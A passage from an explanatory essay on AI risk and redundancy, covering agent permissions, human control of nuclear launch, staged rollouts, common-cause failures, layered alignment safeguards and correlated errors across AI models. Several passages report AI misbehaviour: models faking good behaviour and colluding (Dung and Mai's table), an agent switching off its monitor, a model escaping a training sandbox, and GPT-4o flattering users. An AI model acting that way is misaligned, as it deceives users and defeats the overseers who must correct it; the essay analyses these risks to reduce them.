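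Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen agents' permissions as the agents improve. They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant more. They recommend least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid password or key may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

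### AI authority over nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments. The short Lima statement did not define human control or give either country a way to check on the other.

The following month, the United States enacted a related principle in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. The act declares it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy that a later Congress could change. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human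 control, but it expired without passing.

The commitments are meant to prevent a false alarm from leading to a launch without a human decision. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. An automatic system that acted on the satellite data could have started a nuclear war, and each later false alarm would have carried the same risk.

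One officer's good decision doesn't prove that people are more reliable than machines, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. Simulations offer a little evidence. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave differently, and a simulation can't establish how any model would act in a real crisis, which would differ from everything in its training.

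Keeping AI away from the launch decision could weaken deterrence for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Such a government may want retaliation to be automatic, so that an enemy gains nothing by striking first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, though it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. Countries with missile submarines have less need for such a system, because the submarines would probably survive a first strike and their crews could retaliate.

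AI could regain much of this authority through its advice. The commitments leave countries free to use AI to detect launches and assess threats. If a president has ten minutes to decide and an AI system has written the assessment, the president formally still controls the decision but may have no independent reason to doubt the assessment. A stronger version of the ban would require evidence that doesn't depend on the AI system, such as raw readings from a different kind of sensor.

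### Updating every customer at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers around the world that used its Falcon software. The software expected 20 values and tried to read a 21st, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

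Many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. This is partly why the damage grew faster than the number of machines. A company can fix ten broken computers in an afternoon, but ten thousand have to wait for a limited number of technicians, and the company's other offices can't take over the work because their computers are down too.

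The practice that could be removed is sending an update to everyone at once. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends it to a small group first and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines that crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Many customers already delayed new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting didn't cover this type of file. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollouts for these files and gave customers more control over when to accept them.

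The CrowdStrike failure didn't involve a language model, but AI companies often change a model for all its users within a day or two. A staged rollout works for them only if the fault appears during the waiting period. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small group, who liked it. Excessive flattery can be harder to notice than a crash, which is obvious within minutes, because users may mistake it for good service until many of them compare their experiences.

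Staged rollouts delay security updates, so if criminals are already exploiting a flaw, the customers who get the update last stay exposed for longer. Suppliers therefore keep an emergency route that skips the stages, but as they treat more and more changes as emergencies, they can end up updating everyone at once again. A compromise is to release emergency updates in stages too, with only minutes between them, which would still have caught the CrowdStrike fault.

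### A test for further candidates

To judge whether another AI practice is worth removing, it helps to ask whether removal would cap the largest loss the practice could cause, and whether people could reverse the removal if it turned out to be a mistake. For the first question, Stix and colleagues offer a useful way to assess a loss of control over AI, based on how many people it affects and how badly, and on how hard it would be to stop once it had begun.

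| Practice removed | Best evidence | Does removal cap the largest loss? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology in training data | Resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Partly; fails if the user supplies the information | Yes, by supplying the papers or training again |
| Live internet access in training | One escape stopped after about 2.5 hours; output now stops within 35 seconds of an order | Only while the barriers hold, and only before wider use | Yes, by reconnecting |
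| Unneeded agent permissions | Companies fixed most demonstrated leaks by closing the way out | Yes, for data theft, if every way out is closed | Yes, within minutes |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | False alarm of 1983; simulations | It closes one path to nuclear war, but not human error or bad advice | Yes, but not safely during a crisis |
| Updating every customer at once | 8.5 million machines crashed | Yes, for faults that appear quickly | Yes, by sending the update to everyone |

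Another strong candidate for removal would be an agent's permission to change the settings of the software that monitors it. Few tasks require this permission, and an agent that switches off its monitor can make any other failure last longer. Removing the permission would limit how far a failure could go before somebody noticed, and an administrator could restore the permission in a minute.

Banning AI from reading medical scans does worse on the test. A misread scan can kill a patient, but the error usually harms only that patient unless many hospitals use the same faulty model. A staged rollout would reduce that danger while giving up much less of the benefit. Hospitals could lift the ban later, but that wouldn't help patients whose doctors had missed tumours that the model would have found.

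## When extra copies lower risk and when they raise it

Taleb recommends spare capacity for AI practices that are too useful to remove. Whether a spare makes people safer depends on how many copies must fail before anyone gets hurt.

### When all must fail and when one is enough

Suppose a hospital can send its scans to any of three AI services, and each is down one day in ten. If the breakdowns are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance that all three are down on a given day is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or about one day in three years. In general, if n copies fail independently, each with probability q, the chance that they all fail is qⁿ.

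Now suppose several laboratories each have an AI model that can design a lethal virus, and each laboratory has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its model. One escape is enough to cause a disaster. If p is each laboratory's chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape among n laboratories is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is 4.9 percent a year for 5 laboratories, 39.5 percent for 50 and 99.3 percent for 500. The same formula gives the chance of ruin from repeated exposure to a risk, where n is the number of exposures.

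The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the two cases their usual names in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which is about goods that a whole community shares. Under a best-shot rule, the community gets the largest amount that any one member provides, and under a weakest-link rule it gets the smallest. An AI outage is a best-shot problem, because the hospital needs only one working service. The escape of a lethal capability is a weakest-link problem, because everyone is roughly as safe as the most careless holder allows. If 49 holders each have a 0.1 percent chance of an escape and the fiftieth has a 20 percent chance, the total risk is 23.8 percent. Eliminating the risk from the 49 would only lower the total to 20 percent, while reducing the fiftieth's chance to 0.1 percent would lower it to 4.9 percent.

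In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that players in laboratory games left the effort to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule. If ten agencies could each maintain an emergency backup, perhaps none will. The weakest-link result is more encouraging, but it depends on everyone losing when one person slacks. It doesn't apply to a terrorist, who wants the failure, and may not apply to a careless company that pays for only a small part of the damage.

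An extra copy can lower one risk and raise another. If the hospital sends every scan to three companies instead of one, it loses the service only when all three fail, but a leak at any one of them exposes patients' data. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) gives the example of an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Each engine has a 1 percent chance of exploding and a 9 percent chance of just stopping. Downer compares two engines with four, and the same arithmetic works for one and three.

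| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without exploding | Aircraft lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

Adding a second engine to a plane greatly reduces the risk of losing all power. That risk is then so small that a third engine adds more risk of an explosion than it removes risk of losing power. Boeing used more realistic probabilities and reached a similar conclusion for its 777, which has two engines.

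### Shared causes

Real copies often fail together. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean because the aircraft had flown through volcanic ash. They restarted once it had descended out of the cloud. Before this incident, the industry had thought the failure of all engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 and its identical backup both shut down because each had produced a number too large for it to handle. Downer also describes a Lockheed airliner that had trouble with several engines on one flight because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each.

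Engineers call these common-cause failures, since one event or mistake disables several supposedly separate systems. In the earlier example, three AI services were each down 10 percent of the time. If a tenth of that downtime comes from a cause that hits all three, that cause alone takes everything down 1 percent of the time. The other failures coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, roughly ten times the 0.1 percent for independent services. A fourth service would lower the total to just over 1 percent, but adding more services exposed to the same cause could never bring it below 1 percent.

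In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, written for NASA, Jones (2025) puts the typical share of failures with a common cause at a tenth and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones recommends units that have different technologies and manufacturers and don't share power, controls or a location. A hospital that wants a backup AI service should therefore check whether its second service runs in the same data centre as the first before paying for a third.

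When one failure is enough to cause harm, shared causes slightly lower the risk because some failures happen together instead of on separate occasions. If a tenth of the escapes among the 50 holders came from a cause that hit them all, the chance of at least one escape would fall from 39.5 to 36.4 percent. It would fall to 1 percent only if the holders always failed together.

Dependence also matters when people average several sources instead of switching between them. Suppose N models each estimate the size of a tumour, their errors are typically equally large, and r is the correlation between any two models' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average is then as accurate as an average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent models. If r is 0.5, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. No number of models can be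 equivalent to more than 1/r independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyse such limits and find that they tend to be remarkably low. Researchers have begun to measure how much the errors of real AI models overlap.

Using this effective number to calculate the risk that everything fails at once can be misleading. In the example of the three services, the correlation between failures is only about 0.09, so the formula treats them as equivalent to 2.5 independent services. Putting 2.5 into qⁿ gives a joint failure rate of 0.3 percent, but the true rate is 1.1 percent.

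### Separately written programs

Switching to a backup works when a failure is obvious, such as an outage, but a user may not notice when a program gives a wrong answer. Software engineers therefore proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running every version and accepting the majority's answer. A vote among three versions fails when any two are wrong in the same way, so it is weaker than a backup. If each version is wrong with probability q = 0.1 and the errors are independent, the vote fails at most 2.8 percent of the time.

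Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

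Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that would have been expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and many of these came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this mistake, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. Working at different universities didn't keep students from making the same mistakes, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both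 universities.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

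*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents and supports the original finding. The same specification was given to five agent systems, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is far larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages.

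Voting still cut failures from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting thus protects well against one bad version but much less well against a mistake that most versions share. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that votes among three or five AI-written programs achieved about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all the programs.

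### Perrow's and Sagan's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues that backups can also cause accidents, because every added part can interact with the others in ways nobody foresaw. Downer reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings unpredictable even to its designers. A system with backups also needs a part that detects failures and switches to the backup, and that part can fail too. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth suddenly pitched upwards after a sensor failed by sending a high voltage, even though the sensor had a backup. The designers had assumed that a failed sensor would send no voltage.

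The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to people. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also grow less alert when they expect colleagues to step in, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

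Sagan's example of added risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both rubber seals in a booster joint. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* sets out his account. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters first favoured postponing the launch, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. Other explanations are pressure to launch and a gradual acceptance of danger, and all of these may have contributed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding a safeguard and then releasing a more powerful model because of it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the climber's chalk does harm in the same way.

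Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overstated the dangers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60 percent each have an 84 percent chance that at least one stops an attack, but six guards have no chance. Bunn supposes that each new guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The chance of stopping an attack then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the chance climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn knew of no public data that could settle which assumption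 is right, and proposed getting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

In a later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, insiders could make adding guards backfire. Shirking made this worse, but extra risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself. The backfire follows largely from the model's assumption that infiltration gets easier as guards outnumber the people available to supervise them, so this simulation doesn't settle the matter either.

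Bunn's most useful suggestion is to have enough staff that no one can do anything dangerous alone. People who handle nuclear weapons already work under such a two-person rule. Suppose any of five employees could release a dangerous AI model, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of trying to. The chance of a release that year is 4.9 percent. If two of them have to act together, it falls to about 0.1 percent, as long as one employee's attempt doesn't make another's more likely. The rule raises the number of failures needed for a disaster. It can't do this across 50 companies that each hold a copy, because any of them could release its own. The rule may also fail if two employees believe the same forged order.

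These arguments apply more to careless use of backups than to backups in general. Aviation relies heavily on them, and Downer considers them engineers' most important tool for making complex systems reliable. He mainly objects to using them to calculate a reliability that nobody has measured.

### Layers of AI safety

AI developers make a similar calculation when they combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that a disaster would require all of them to fail. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

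Nobody could confirm the one-in-ten-billion figure by testing, because it depends on the assumption that failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for separately written programs at very low failure rates.

Dung and Mai therefore ask which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They consider seven techniques, each a way to train or design an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm:

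- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then trains a stronger system on the results.
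- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals.

They judged each technique against seven conditions. The table lists the techniques that each condition might defeat.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
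| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
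| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to add to today's methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent methods would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, while representation engineering should cope with all but the last of the other conditions that threaten debate. Dung and Mai want more research on combining the two for this reason, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

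The table rests on the researchers' judgement, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A weakness in the table means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques that share one won't necessarily fail together. Some entries are also doubtful. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but suggest in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, they mark the danger of extreme capability as unclear in the table but treat it as a weakness in the text. These two techniques look best in the table, so their advantage may be smaller than it appears.

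Even so, the analysis gives a good reason to choose safeguards by how much their failures overlap as well as by how often each one fails. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. A developer could add one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, or one that fails 20 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. Both safeguards would fail together 5 percent of the time if the developer added the more reliable one, but only 2 percent of the time with the less reliable one. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing research on techniques with different weaknesses, and being more cautious about building dangerous systems while the weaknesses of the available techniques overlap so much.

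Overlap between safeguards matters even more when many organizations hold the same dangerous model. Suppose 50 companies each protect it with three safeguards, each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a company loses control only if all three fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one company loses control is 4.9 percent a year. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three of that company's safeguards, the chance rises to about 42 percent.

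## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI service protects a hospital from outages, but it can catch the first one's mistakes only if it gets different cases wrong. If models from different companies share most of their errors, their users are still in a monoculture, where many people rely on the same or very similar models and so make the same mistakes.

### How a more accurate shared tool can do harm

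In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, each firm either ranks job candidates itself or uses an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm that uses it. The firms then take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

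Suppose two firms choose among three candidates, who are worth 10, 9 and 0 to either firm. Each firm ranks them using its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, and a ranking is either correct or puts the best candidate last. Each recruiter makes this mistake 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, while the algorithm makes it 0.4 percent of the time. If both firms use their recruiters, they miss the best candidate only when both recruiters err, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they miss her 0.4 percent of the time, and the average combined value of the two hires falls from 18.975 to 18.96. Neither firm will switch back to its recruiter while the other keeps using the algorithm, because its own hire would then be worth 9.476 on average instead of 9.48.

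The loss in this example is tiny. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a similar example with three firms and four candidates, where each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another of their examples, the loss is about 4 percent. The result also depends on the model of ranking errors. Under one standard model, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and under another, a firm may even gain by using the same list as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. I think the theorem is better evidence that firms will give up variety than that they will lose much by doing so.

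### Agreement on wrong answers

Firms could avoid sharing one algorithm by buying from different companies, but this helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Each leaderboard had more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the newest models dated from around the end of 2024. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

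On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the HELM questions, which had four options, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them.

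Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. The models most worth asking for a second opinion are therefore the least likely to correct each other.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

When models share errors, the same people may lose out repeatedly. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure how many people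 the models treated unfairly.

Older commercial systems had a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine systems for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, the competing systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

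The effect on a whole job market is less clear, because a firm that rejects one applicant usually hires another. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 30 firms each filled one post. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, since the favourites had several offers to choose from. But the firms hired fewer of the best applicants than when they used different models. The firms did best when each used one of the AI companies' latest models. A random mix of older and newer models was more varied, but in this simulation the latest models' greater accuracy mattered more.

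That average is of little use to a rejected applicant. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

### Forecasts and judgements

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so they were old by the time the study appeared. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. They barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the usual formula gives 1.2.

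These correlations overstate how far the models share faults. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, although neither has made a mistake. Still, all three models shared at least one real fault. On average, they overestimated the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points. The Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of them, though its members could follow the news while a question was open.

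Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. But only 179 questions were suitable, so the test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

Running many copies of one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a betting market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, bet on which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies didn't help either. The questions came from a test built around popular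 misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more common than usual.

Tests find that recent frontier models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. It was right 93.3 percent of the time, so voting removed only a small part of the error. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other.

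*FinGREAT* (2026) tested still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, which each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages. They both misclassified 27 of the same passages, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about two or three. Some of the passages may be ambiguous. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so weaker models were sometimes right where the top two were both wrong.

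The table gives the average correlation between errors in each group and the number of independent sources the group is equivalent to. Spiro's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, which are based only on whether each answer was right or wrong.

| Study | Models | Correlation | Worth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 of 10 |
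| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five small open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Models could fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each miss 10 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones, independently within each half. Each model misses 30 percent of the questions overall. Both models will miss the same 13 percent of questions, more than the 9 percent expected without accounting for difficulty.

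*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies made this mistake. The criticism carries some weight because Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 leaderboard study and Manish Raghavan on the 2021 theorem. They reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a baseline that allows some questions to be harder than others and some wrong answers to be more likely to be chosen. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than the baseline predicted.

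Jo and colleagues point out that the new baseline also has a problem. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI, so they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If a test includes only OpenAI's models, a question they all get wrong looks like a hard one. When Jo and colleagues analysed only those models, they found almost no excess agreement. When they added other companies' models, some of which got these questions right, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models appeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

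Part of the earlier finding still holds. The 451 mostly open-weight models in the Hugging Face data fell into two groups that didn't match their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. The groups corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families, so hard questions can't account for all of the agreement. For HELM, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models err independently or are all so alike that their shared errors look like question difficulty. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Across 24 models, the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model.

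When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the average correlation between frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by how well small open-weight models did, and those models' errors had almost nothing in common with the frontier models' errors. The adjustment therefore couldn't account for questions that are hard specifically for strong models.

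The criticism doesn't change the error rate a hospital has to plan for when it uses one model as a backup for another. In the example above, both models are wrong 13 percent of the time, whatever the reason. The reason matters when the hospital decides what to do about the errors. A differently trained model may help if the models share a fault from their training, but it won't if the cases are hard for every model.

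### Ways to restore variety, and what they cost

The easiest way to reduce shared mistakes is to make copies of one model behave differently. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Running the copies at different levels of randomness reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Even with roles, ten copies were worth only about two independent forecasters. Small models from four different developers had slightly less correlated errors, at 0.40.

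Developers could also change how they train models. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open-weight model Tulu 3 before and after training on preferred answers. In the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.1 percent. Skipping this training would therefore add variety but reduce accuracy. It also might not make different companies' models less alike. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models from different developers a short course of similar training, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly.

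Mixing strong and weak models makes a group's judgments more independent, but the weak models' mistakes also count in the vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, better than the six alone but worse than the 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier models were only a little more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed group beat the same three models by 71.3 to 68 percent.

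A better approach is to choose models that are both accurate and different. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every allowed way of combining five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. The best combination used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and two forecasts from an open-weight model that they had trained for forecasting. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but removing it reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts differed more from the others. GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were so similar that removing either model barely reduced accuracy. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new questions.

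Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided that problem by using 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models, then testing the weights on 94 questions settled after the models' training had ended. The weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This approach requires past cases with known answers, such as a hospital may have for tumours, so it can't be used for an unprecedented emergency.

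Different types of AI may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized models built for marking work made correlated errors, perhaps partly because the human markers followed unwritten conventions. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human review and rule-based checks where possible. If a doctor doubts a model's reading of a scan, a biopsy is likely to be a better check than another model because it doesn't depend on the scan.

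## Single points of failure in the supply of AI models

Models that make different mistakes can still stop working at the same time if they depend on the same supplier. A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time. The company that trained the model is the obvious single point of failure for an AI service, but the service also depends on suppliers its customers may never have heard of.

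### What one request needs

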